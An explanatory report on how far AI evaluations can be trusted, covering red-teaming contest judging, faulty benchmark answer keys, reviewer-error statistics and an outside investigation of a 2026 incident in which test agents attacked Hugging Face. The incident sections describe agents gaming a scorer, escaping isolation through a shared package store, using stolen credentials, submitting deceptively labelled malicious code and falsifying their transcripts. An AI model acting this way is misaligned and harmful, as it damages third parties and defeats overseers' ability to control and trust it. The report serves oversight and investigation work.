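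Human reviewers could do little about this. A participant whose submission failed could make a limited number of appeals a day to a stronger model, and after that could ask a person at UK AISI to review it. This rescued genuine findings that the automatic judges had wrongly rejected. But participants had no reason to appeal an acceptance, so a false finding that passed the first judges never reached a person by this route. Experts from UK AISI also helped to calibrate the automatic judges, which may have prevented some false acceptances. The US AI Safety Institute joined as co-judge, which Gray Swan (2025) announced on 2 April, four days before the competition closed.

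The organisers used tougher checks when they turned the findings into a benchmark. They first put the submissions through a stricter model judge, which was told to reject two of the loopholes, where the user had supplied the content or had tricked the agent into believing that a forbidden act was allowed. They then sampled up to five of the attacks that passed for each model and scenario, 4,700 in all, and replayed them against 19 models. To replay an attack, they cut off the agent's last response and had a model continue from there. These checks decided which attacks entered the benchmark, but a finding could win a prize without passing them.

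Replaying an attack exposes flukes. If an attack works 2% of the time, a participant who tries it 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one success to submit. The transcript will look just like one from an attack that always works, but a single replay will fail 98% of the time. The participant has not lied, since the agent really did fail, but a reader who takes the finding as a dependable weakness will be wrong. Replaying the attack many times and publishing the success rate is better than accepting or rejecting it on one attempt. Replay cannot catch a misjudged finding, because the agent will say "week-end" every time it is asked, and the same judge will accept it again.

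*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition in which 464 participants held 271,588 chats, submitted 67,634 of them for judging and had 8,648 accepted. The success rate is therefore 3.2% of chats or 12.8% of submissions, and readers comparing competitions need to know which rate each organiser used. The researchers replayed 2,679 accepted attacks, and many failed on the model they had originally beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

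Those totals exclude only exact duplicates. Dziemian and colleagues gave each attack a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the text does, and deleted repeats of the same hash for the same model and scenario. A participant who changed a comma therefore had two findings. When they later grouped the successful attacks by similarity of meaning, one group contained 63 nearly identical texts from the same person, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. They left such repetition in the data because they saw no clearly right way to remove it. Merging too few findings would count one weakness 63 times, but merging too many might hide a second weakness that looks similar. For a developer deciding what to repair, the 8,648 findings amount to far fewer independent ones, as correlated reports do in a joint test.

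### What the prizes rewarded

Gray Swan divided $171,800 among the winners in 2025. About half, $86,000, went to the people with the most accepted findings. Another $45,000 came from three pools that Gray Swan divided equally among accepted findings, though only the first 15,000 findings counted. Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* gives an example in which 3,000 findings share a $15,000 pool, so each earns $5. A false finding that the judges accepted before the limit was reached earned as much as a true one and reduced the other participants' shares.

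The published prize rules did not penalize rejected submissions, so F in the earlier condition for honest reporting, the loss from being caught, was close to zero. A participant who thought a doubtful finding had a 10% chance of acceptance could expect to earn 50 cents on average by submitting it. If Gray Swan had deducted $1 for each rejection, the same submission would have lost 40 cents on average, and only findings with a better than one-in-six chance of acceptance would have been worth submitting. But a deduction also discourages honest participants with unusual findings that the judges may not understand. GSMA, the mobile operators' association, has a milder rule in its *Gen AI Red Team Challenge*, where failed attempts carry no penalty but the participant with the higher acceptance rate wins a tie.

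Gray Swan counted one finding per participant for each combination of model and scenario. This stopped people from earning twice for the same success but rewarded them for reusing a trick on other models. A participant with a widely effective trick therefore had little reason to look for another until the first stopped earning. The top five participants tied at 924 findings each, and Gray Swan broke the tie by speed. Since 924 is 21 × 44, they had probably reached the maximum the rules allowed. The top ten had 8,955 findings between them, at least 14% of all accepted findings.

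The first person to defeat a given model in every scenario of a week's set also received a $300 bonus. Winning it depended on the hardest scenario, so one false acceptance there could be worth the whole $300. Only the $10,000 set aside for over-refusals, when an agent turned down a harmless request, came with a real rule against repetition. Each participant's entries had to differ meaningfully from one another, even across models and scenarios. Applying that rule to 62,000 attacks would have taken far more judging.

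The competitions have continued. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds of the follow-up through August 2026, and Gray Swan's *Latest News* page for October 2026 lists a challenge with $300,000 in prizes. New rounds keep the attacks current, but they also make it more useful for contestants to learn what a judge will accept, unless the organisers keep changing the judges too.

### When experts pass a faulty question

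A wrong finding in a red-teaming competition adds one to a total, but a wrong answer in a benchmark's answer key does more lasting damage because every model that answers the question correctly loses marks. Benchmark organisers know this and employ expert reviewers, but audits of four well-known tests still found high error rates.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from specialists in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used one of its agents and some outside experts to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions. There were 321 of these, according to Ríos (2025) in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*. FutureHouse, as quoted in the LessWrong post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, found that 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the questions had answers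 that conflicted directly with peer-reviewed papers. About half the answers had support in the literature, and the remaining fifth depended on interpretation.

FutureHouse blamed the incentives behind the test. Its makers wanted questions that the best models of the time would fail, and a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Suppose contributors send in 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answers, and the models fail all 50 but only a tenth of the 950 sound ones. The organisers keep 145 questions, and about a third of those have wrong answers, compared with one in 20 of the original submissions. The expert reviewers then had to check a set of questions with a much higher error rate than the contributors' submissions. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, they spent only a few minutes on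 each question and did not have to check its accuracy fully.

FutureHouse's figure is also uncertain, because a published paper can be wrong and a specialist may know better. The company had also noticed the errors while testing its own agent on the questions, so it had some interest in blaming the answer key. An update to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers* records that the benchmark's makers ran a separate check and reported an error rate of 18%. Counting disagreement among the experts differently raised this to 25%. Even an 18% error rate is large for a test on which companies compete over a few points.

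Epoch AI's mathematicians had vetted the problems in FrontierMath, the benchmark OpenAI paid for. In May 2026, Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch published a new version on 12 June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, together 42% of the original 350. This audit covered the whole set, so it has no sampling error. But Epoch was checking its own work, and few outsiders can look for errors it missed because all but 12 of the remaining 338 problems are private.

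SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. The model reads a description of the problem and writes a change to the code, and a program then runs tests on the result. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's second review, which concentrated on 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. Most often, the tests required a detail that the description did not mention, such as a particular function name.

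That percentage applies only to tasks on which o3 struggled. About 82 of those were faulty, so at least 16% of the 500 tasks have serious faults. The audit was also bound to miss tests so weak that wrong solutions pass, because models succeed at those tasks and a sample of failures excludes them. OpenAI separately found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, apparently because it had seen details of the solutions in training.

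OpenAI recommended that developers use SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents that could run the code, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the full set. Five engineers per task, working in parallel, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. The engineers were more than twice as likely to say that a task's main fault was tests that let incomplete work pass.

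The 445 tasks that the filter did not flag got no closer review. If a tenth of them were also broken, the engineers' figure would rise from 34% to 40%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, another developer's separate audit of the whole set, estimated that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable. The two audits' figures are not quite comparable, because a task with overly lenient tests is broken but not unsolvable.

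### Estimating errors without an answer key

Three engineers had approved each task in SWE-bench Verified, and a panel of three models accepted the "week-end" transcript. An organiser wants to know how far to trust each reviewer, but usually has no correct answers to check their judgments against. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate the correct answers and the reviewers' error rates together. Their method rates reviewers as more reliable when they tend to agree with the probable answers, and gives more reliable reviewers more weight in estimating those answers.

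The method starts from a guess, usually the majority vote on each item. It treats that guess as true and calculates how often each reviewer wrongly accepts items and how often they wrongly reject them. It uses these error rates to calculate the probability that each item is genuine, giving more weight to the better reviewers. It then recalculates the error rates from the new probabilities and repeats both calculations until the numbers stop changing.

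Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each vote on the same 1,000 red-team findings, half of which are genuine. Unknown to the organiser, Ana and Ben are right 90% of the time and Carl 60%. Each is equally prone to both kinds of error, and their errors are unrelated. On average, the votes will come out like this:

| Votes | Findings | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 490 | 99% |
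| Ana and Ben against Carl | 330 | 98% |
| Ana and Carl against Ben | 90 | 60% |
| Ben and Carl against Ana | 90 | 60% |

The organiser sees only the first two columns. Ana agrees with the majority on 490 + 330 + 90 = 910 findings, so the first estimate of her accuracy is 91%. Ben's is the same, and Carl's is 67%. These estimates are a little too high because each reviewer's own vote counts towards the majority. In the next round, the method gives Carl less weight, and the estimates fall to about 90%, 90% and 61%. After more rounds, they settle at the true values of 90%, 90% and 60%.

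The last column then follows from Bayes' rule. If Ana and Carl accept a finding and Ben rejects it, the odds that it is genuine are

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.1 ÷ 0.9) × (0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 1.5

or 60%. Ana and Ben cancel out, and only Carl's weak opinion is left. A simple majority vote treats this finding just like one that Ana and Ben both accept, although the second is 98% certain. The organiser now knows to send the 180 findings on which Ana and Ben disagree to a fourth reviewer, and can leave the other 820 alone.

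All of this depends on the reviewers' errors being unrelated. Suppose that Ana is still right 90% of the time, but Ben and Carl learned the job from the same faulty guide, so they now vote alike on every finding and are right on 70%. All three agree on 660 findings (630 where they are right and 30 where they are wrong), and Ana disagrees with the other two on the remaining 340. Ben and Carl always form the majority, so they match the majority verdict 100% of the time, while Ana matches it 66% of the time. The method therefore gives Ben and Carl all the weight, and the next round changes nothing. It rates them as perfect and Ana as poor, and it assigns full confidence to all 1,000 verdicts, although 300 are wrong.

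More findings would not help, because two perfect reviewers and a colleague who is right 66% of the time would produce exactly the same votes. The organiser needs information from outside the votes. If it included 50 findings whose true status it already knew, Ana would get about 45 of them right and Ben and Carl about 35 each, which is nearly always enough to show who is better. The audits of the four benchmarks also used outside information, such as published papers and the results of 64 attempts at a task. But an organiser can plant only the kinds of false finding it has already thought of, and nobody could add the "week-end" transcript to the set until somebody had read it.

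## Incident investigations that depend on the developer's records

After an incident inside an AI company, the company has the transcripts, and outside investigators read what it gives them. The organiser of a red-teaming contest, by contrast, runs the platform, so it can reread any transcript.

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR employees Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices working out what the agents had done. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they describe the gaps in their evidence in detail, so readers can see which conclusions depend on OpenAI's word.

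### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. From 7 July, it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered they could leave messages for other agents in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

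Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they acted as if an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so an agent could have got full marks by submitting the generated flag.

OpenAI did not notice any of this for a week, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data had been affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July. By then, the agents that had led the attack had stopped running, and nobody had been collecting records for an investigation.

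### Seven questions about eighteen days

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said that an agent first gained administrator access to the package store on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. Hugging Face's account and the transcripts both support the end date. The investigators had no mandate to check the start date.

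Nearly all the investigators' evidence dates from 7 July or later, and both Forlini and a short summary by Greenblatt give 7 to 13 July as the period in scope. OpenAI had replaced the package store on 6 July, which it says erased all the earlier messages. The only transcript the investigators saw from before the replacement was one they had requested, from the first agent known to have gained administrator access. In it, the agent comes across a message board that other agents were already using. OpenAI has said publicly that agents had used such boards in training since May, and that they went on compromising its own systems after 13 July. The report can therefore explain how one message board grew, but not how agents came to build message boards.

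On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the nature of ExploitGym contributed. The first six were close to questions METR had published in an earlier proposal, and OpenAI asked for the seventh.

The agreement excluded several other questions that METR had proposed, including how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs.

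This made the findings lopsided. The investigators reported that impossible tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark OpenAI had not written, contributed to the incident, but they could not investigate whether OpenAI's training had contributed too. One OpenAI researcher told them that the agents had learned in training to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. This might explain why the agents took orders from strangers on a message board, but the investigators could not look into it further. A reader who learns only that the benchmark contributed may blame it too much.

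The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes the access METR requested in its proposal, before the terms of this investigation were known. The table compares the requested access with what the investigators got.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Use of every model involved, to try to reproduce the behaviour | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not of the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack |
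| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
| For the deepest investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed questions |
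| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

Lack of access to the model limited the investigators' conclusions most. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, so its own researchers could not use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented anyone from testing whether the model would still cheat if it had a solvable task or was told plainly that no scorer would read its transcript. The investigators could describe what the agents wrote and did before joining the attack, but could not determine which of those circumstances mattered. They also had to rely on OpenAI's statement that the model was a research prototype not intended for release.

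### What OpenAI could remove

OpenAI gave the investigators free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 at normal prices, and raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. It also supplied transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. But the investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They had to request each set of records from OpenAI's staff, who retrieved it.

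Before starting, the investigators secured the right to describe the broad scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could redact anything else that was not already public, which included nearly everything they learned. METR (2025) had accepted tighter terms for an earlier review of OpenAI's methods, under which it needed the company's approval to publish its post.

The investigators state at the top of the report that, apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. If OpenAI had cut a major finding and refused to let the report mention the cut, the investigators could have protected themselves by withholding or rewording the statement. Readers would then have known that something important was missing, though not what.

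Most of the noted redactions concern the unreleased model, the agents' budget sizes and details of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI also allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, while the private version of the report had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and marked where they were unsure of the meaning. For a finding about motives, withholding the exact words matters more than withholding a number, because those words are the evidence and a reader cannot reinterpret a paraphrase.

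OpenAI's feedback covered more than confidential information, and after receiving it, Wijk and colleagues made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They received the last redactions and edits on 24 August and published two days later, at the same time as OpenAI published its own report.

The two reports appeared together but are not independent accounts. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside assessment informed its analysis, and both drew on OpenAI's records. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was not part of their job. Hugging Face's own account, published on 29 July, is better corroboration for the break-in because it draws on logs that OpenAI did not control. Wijk and colleagues relied on it, along with OpenAI's timeline, for some of the technical details. However,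 Hugging Face's logs could not show what the agents had said to one another, so OpenAI was the only source for the agents' reasoning and collaboration.

### From 285 selected transcripts to 1,300

The original plan allowed only two days on site. On arrival, the investigators received about 80 transcripts and a partial reconstruction of the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the board's full record of 1.2 million entries, most of which are fragments of files that agents had split up to send. In their first draft, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they did not know how complete the records were.

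OpenAI later explained that its staff had found these roughly 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the steps in the break-in. Transcripts selected this way are useful for reconstructing the break-in, but they are a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part, because the search favours those that did. The search can also easily miss what the agents were doing before they turned to Hugging Face.

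On 3 August, the investigators proposed a broader set of records. They also offered to go ahead with what they had if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that assembling everything they had asked for would take substantial extra time. It invited them back for 5 and 6 August to ask questions and continue the analysis.

On that second visit, they measured how much was missing. They drew 100 random messages from the message board, 15 of which concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and could trace only three of those 15 to a transcript. That result is compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 4% to 48%, so the transcripts probably covered less than half of the attack. OpenAI then repeated the test with about 300 messages and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to roughly 20% to 30%. Allowing for transcripts that its search had missed, it put the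 share at about 30%.

OpenAI changed its mind just after this result, and perhaps because of it. On 12 August, it sent the investigators its figures and invited them back to study a fuller set of transcripts. The new transcripts came from a search for every ExploitGym run between 7 and 13 July that contained both the message board's address and the two letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, 1,074 from the unreleased model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. Including the earlier transcripts and excluding duplicates, the investigators now had about 1,300.

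OpenAI's staff still ran the search, but anyone can understand a rule like this, and it leaves no room for judging which agents look interesting. The fuller set also changed the investigators' account in ways that a report published after the first two days would have missed. After the second visit, they were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. On the third, they could follow messages from writer to reader and saw that the attack had grown out of large projects to fool the scorer. They learned that "PHASEONE", which they had taken for a phase of one of these projects, was the name of an agent, usually the one that had organised much of the work. They also found that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

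### Tracing a hundred messages

On the third visit, the investigators repeated their completeness test with 100 new messages and the larger set of transcripts. The test compares messages from the package store with transcripts from the system that ran the agents. If OpenAI had left out an agent's transcript, by accident or on purpose, that agent's messages would still be on the board with no known author. Hiding the agent completely would have required removing its messages too, and probably other agents' replies to them.

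An appendix to the report gives these results:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely author, but its transcript ends before the message | 3 |
| Found the author, but a system reset had erased that part of its transcript | 2 |
| Found the likely author, but not the action, for no known reason | 1 |
| Found the agent that probably wrote a script that sent the message | 1 |
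| Found no author | 1 |

The table's rows add up to 101. The text counts six messages with a known or likely author but no matching action, while the table has seven, so one message may appear twice. The error makes little difference to the result, but readers can catch it only because the investigators published the counts.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The 90% figure is suitably cautious, since 93 successes in 100 are compatible with a true share between about 86% and 97%. The 95% claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone justifies. With one author missing out of 100, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the missing share is about 4.7%, which supports "over 95%" but not "well over".

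A perfect result would have left some doubt too. Suppose that an investigator traces 100 random messages and finds every author. If a share p of all messages had no author in the set, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − p)^100. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^100 = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

So even if 100 checks find no failures, as much as about 3% of the messages could still be missing, or roughly 1,900 of the 63,000 that the investigators identified, not counting files. Dividing three by the number of checks gives this upper bound approximately. Lowering it to 1% would take about 300 checks without a failure.

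The bound applies to messages, not agents. A missing agent that wrote a tenth of all the messages would almost certainly turn up in a sample of 100, while one that wrote ten messages would have less than a 2% chance of doing so. The test is therefore good at detecting a missing organiser but nearly useless for detecting a quiet agent that did one important thing. It also cannot detect agents that communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication through the package store. The investigators found this estimate plausible but did not check it carefully.

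An AI agent did the tracing, and its instructions to search exhaustively and try again creatively when it failed could have led it to accept a weak match. The earlier test is somewhat reassuring, because a less refined version of the method did report failures when most of the authors were missing. A direct check would be to remove ten transcripts from the set without telling the tracing agent, and see whether it still claimed to find who wrote the messages in them.

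### Transcripts that the agents had altered

A complete set of transcripts can still contain false entries. OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. But the agents had a reason to change the record, since they were acting as though a scorer would read it. The investigators found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, that an agent had falsified the record of at least one of its actions, so that the transcript showed a command that never ran or a result that the command did not produce.

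All the alterations they found were small tests and easy to spot, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The model that searched for altered passages also missed some known cases, so 96 is a minimum. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to undetectable changes, there should have been intermediate cases, and they saw none. They also found no agent that had managed to change earlier parts of its transcript. These are reasonable arguments that large-scale falsification was unlikely, but they depend on the same searches.

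The alterations do little to weaken the main account of the attack, which draws on messages that many agents wrote and read, and on Hugging Face's own records. The agents' reasoning seems unaltered, since a search found no agents planning to falsify it. The alterations most weaken claims that something did not happen. For example, if the transcripts show no agent deceiving people on a large scale, that could now be because an agent removed the evidence. Tamper-evident logs, stored where agents could not reach them, would have made that explanation much easier to reject.

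The record of the message board has a similar weakness. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, after agents had obtained administrator access to the package store and could have changed or deleted messages. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw them succeed, and they think significant alteration is unlikely. But they had no transcripts from the final days before the copy, when the agents were most able to alter the record.

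The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. They tested the method on about 139,000 known times by hiding each one and estimating it from its neighbours. The typical error was about 12 seconds, but the worst was around nine hours. The estimates were also within a few minutes of the exact times OpenAI supplied for 20 actions. The estimates are precise enough to show that agents abandoned other projects for Hugging Face on 11 July, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents had an idea first, especially near the beginning or end of a transcript.

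### An analyst from the same family

Three people could not have read all the transcripts. Many were millions of tokens long, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Reading 1,300 transcripts of that length would take 65,000 hours. The investigators therefore had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, do most of the reading. These analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which was also too much for three people to check properly.

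Some of the analysis agents' mistakes were ordinary. One agent left out a large amount of data from an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A more worrying kind of mistake involved an agent in the attack that had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent that wrote up this episode did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the behaviour, the second agent suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too alarming, because other agents had approved the submission.

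GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. A human investigator who did this would have colleagues with other views, but the other investigators here were copies of the same model, so agreement between them adds little evidence, as with a shared judge in the joint tests. A model from another developer would probably have different blind spots, although OpenAI might hesitate to send its transcripts to a rival. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines.

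The investigators also could not rule out deliberate deception. Cotra told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that they did not believe the model had deceived them but had no way to confirm it. Greenblatt half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) treats the case as a real-world test of whether people can rely on AI to counter a rogue AI, and thinks the result fell short. His warning is fair, but the investigators could not have made sense of this much material in the time they had without AI help.

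The reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol matters more for some findings than for others. People can check a quoted message against the record and use a simple text search to count the agents that visited the board. The finding about motives is weaker. Analysis agents examined 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. When asked for each agent's main motive, the analysis agents chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to inspect these labels closely, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

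Still, the result revised an important part of the earlier account. Before the investigation, The Decoder reported OpenAI as saying that its agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal solutions. The investigators showed that the agents could already generate the flags, so stealing solutions cannot be the whole explanation. This conclusion does not depend on how GPT-5.6 Sol labelled motives.

The findings are weakest where an analysis agent searched for something and found little. The investigators ran 12 such searches over the full set of transcripts. The search for agents that considered alerting a human returned ten passages, but only three to six were genuine, and none of those agents alerted anyone. An earlier search for deception had missed the altered transcripts. A low count may mean that the behaviour was rare or that the analysis agent was bad at recognising it, and the investigators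 had no independent measure of how much it missed.

### Was it independent?

OpenAI described the work as an "independent investigation". Some readers objected to the word "independent" because OpenAI had chosen the dates, agreed to the questions, selected or retrieved the records, supplied the analyst and redacted the report. It could also decline to invite the same investigators after the next incident. These critics thought the company had gained the good publicity of an outside investigation without accepting the scrutiny. Some wanted a neutral body with powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, and a law requiring companies to submit to it after serious incidents.

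One critic argued that the investigators should have insisted on the missing records or publicly refused to continue. The single June transcript showed that agents were already coordinating before the main period began, so the evidence of how the behaviour started was in records that the investigators did not have. The investigators replied that root causes were outside the agreed scope. That is true, and they said so clearly in the report, but it does not answer the objection that a narrow scope can make a company look more cooperative than it is.

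Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and that a harsh report might discourage developers from voluntarily bringing in outsiders after serious incidents. They say these considerations affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims. They consider the investigation a strong precedent because OpenAI let them in while its own inquiry was under way and gave them more data when they asked.

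The history of the drafts supports part of this defence. OpenAI could have stopped after the first two days, when the investigators had 285 selected transcripts and a draft full of caveats. Instead, it invited them back twice, and each visit produced a longer and more damaging report. A company that wanted only favourable publicity would probably not have supplied the transcripts that revealed tampering.

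The critics have a stronger argument about future investigations. This developer's cooperation does not oblige it or anyone else to do the same again. Another company could offer two days and 285 transcripts and still cite this investigation as its model. The precedent would be more valuable if developers committed in advance to its best features, such as a simple search rule, the tracing test and the right to publish the terms. For now, readers can give considerable weight to the report's account of what happened on the message board. They should allow for some softening in its tone, and they should not treat its lack of information about training as evidence that nothing went wrong there.

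### When a contractor is involved

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, but other tests that went wrong in 2026 involved outside partners. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later said that incidents involving UK AISI and Irregular, a contractor that tests AI models for security risks, were separate from the Hugging Face attack. Those incidents may be the ones involving testing partners that OpenAI disclosed in August and blamed partly on how the tests were set up.

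That account of the cause comes from OpenAI. A developer has an interest in blaming the test set-up if someone else was responsible for it, just as a contractor has an interest in blaming the model. To judge between them, an investigator would need to know what each had told the other about the test environment. If the developer took the contractor's word that every target was an imitation, and the contractor took the developer's word that the agent had no internet access, both could have acted in good faith and still left the agent able to reach a real company.

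OpenAI made a similar mistake without a contractor. It intended to isolate its ExploitGym agents, but they shared a package store that does not separate users' activity, and they used it to reach each other and the internet. Before a test starts, the parties can write down who is responsible for closing each route, then try to reach an outside address from inside the environment. After an incident, the investigator needs both parties' logs and the messages where they agreed on the set-up, because each party's account may leave out its own wrong assumption.

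## Technical ways to check a claim without seeing the secret

After a failed test, a developer and its contractor may each refuse to hand over logs that contain trade secrets. Developers have the same problem with model weights, and evaluators have it with test questions. Cryptographers and chip makers have developed ways to check certain facts about a file without showing it to anyone. Some of these methods take almost no computing time, while others were until recently too slow for all but very small models.

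### Secrets on both sides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes a mutual privacy problem, in which each party needs something the other has reason to keep secret. A developer wants to protect its weights, which can cost tens of millions of dollars to train. An evaluator wants to keep its questions out of the training data, and questions about subjects such as cyberattacks may themselves be dangerous. The evaluator may also want to hide its scoring method, because a developer that knows the method can build a model to satisfy it.

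Usually one side has to expose something it wants to keep secret. If the evaluator uses the developer's interface, the test questions pass through the developer's computers. Bucknall and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" part of the ARC-AGI puzzle test and not the fully held-out part. If the developer sends the model's weights to the evaluator instead, thieves have a second place to steal them from. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, preferred to have evaluators work on the developer's premises but thought this wasn't feasible at the time. For remote work, they recommended technical safeguards, including secure hardware, backed by contracts.

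Hiding the questions also makes a test's errors harder to find. Private tests can contain errors, as FrontierMath did, and OpenAI found its grader's mistakes about Claude only by reading the answers. A developer that sees neither the questions nor the answers cannot point out such errors, so someone else needs to review a private test before anyone relies on it.

### Fixing a file before the result is known

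The easiest method is a hash commitment. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string called a digest (64 characters for the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same digest, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same digest. A developer commits to a checkpoint by publishing its digest. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the digest, and a match shows that it is the file the developer committed to.

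An evaluator can commit to a test set or a prediction in the same way, but a prediction needs an extra step. If the evaluator publishes the digest of "the model will solve 31% of the tasks", the developer can hash the same sentence with every percentage from 0 to 100 and see which digest matches. The evaluator prevents this by adding a long random number to the sentence before hashing it, and reveals the sentence and the number afterwards.

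The party making the commitment could still cheat by publishing 101 commitments, one for each percentage, and later opening only the correct one. A public register of every commitment would expose this, because readers could count them. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) limits the claim to existence and integrity, meaning that the file existed by a certain date and has not changed since. Even an honest commitment therefore doesn't show that a test set is sound, because a faulty test set also produces a valid digest.

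Hashing a file and publishing 64 characters takes almost no effort. Some of the proof systems described below need a more elaborate commitment, which lets the developer prove facts about parts of the weights. The commitment in *FlashProve-Next* (2026) takes about 32 bytes of storage per parameter, or 64 in its fuller form. A model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 2.2 terabytes, 16 times the size of the model itself at two bytes per parameter. The developer has to create the commitment only once, since *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that later audits can reuse a commitment to published weights.

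### Is the interface serving the stated model?

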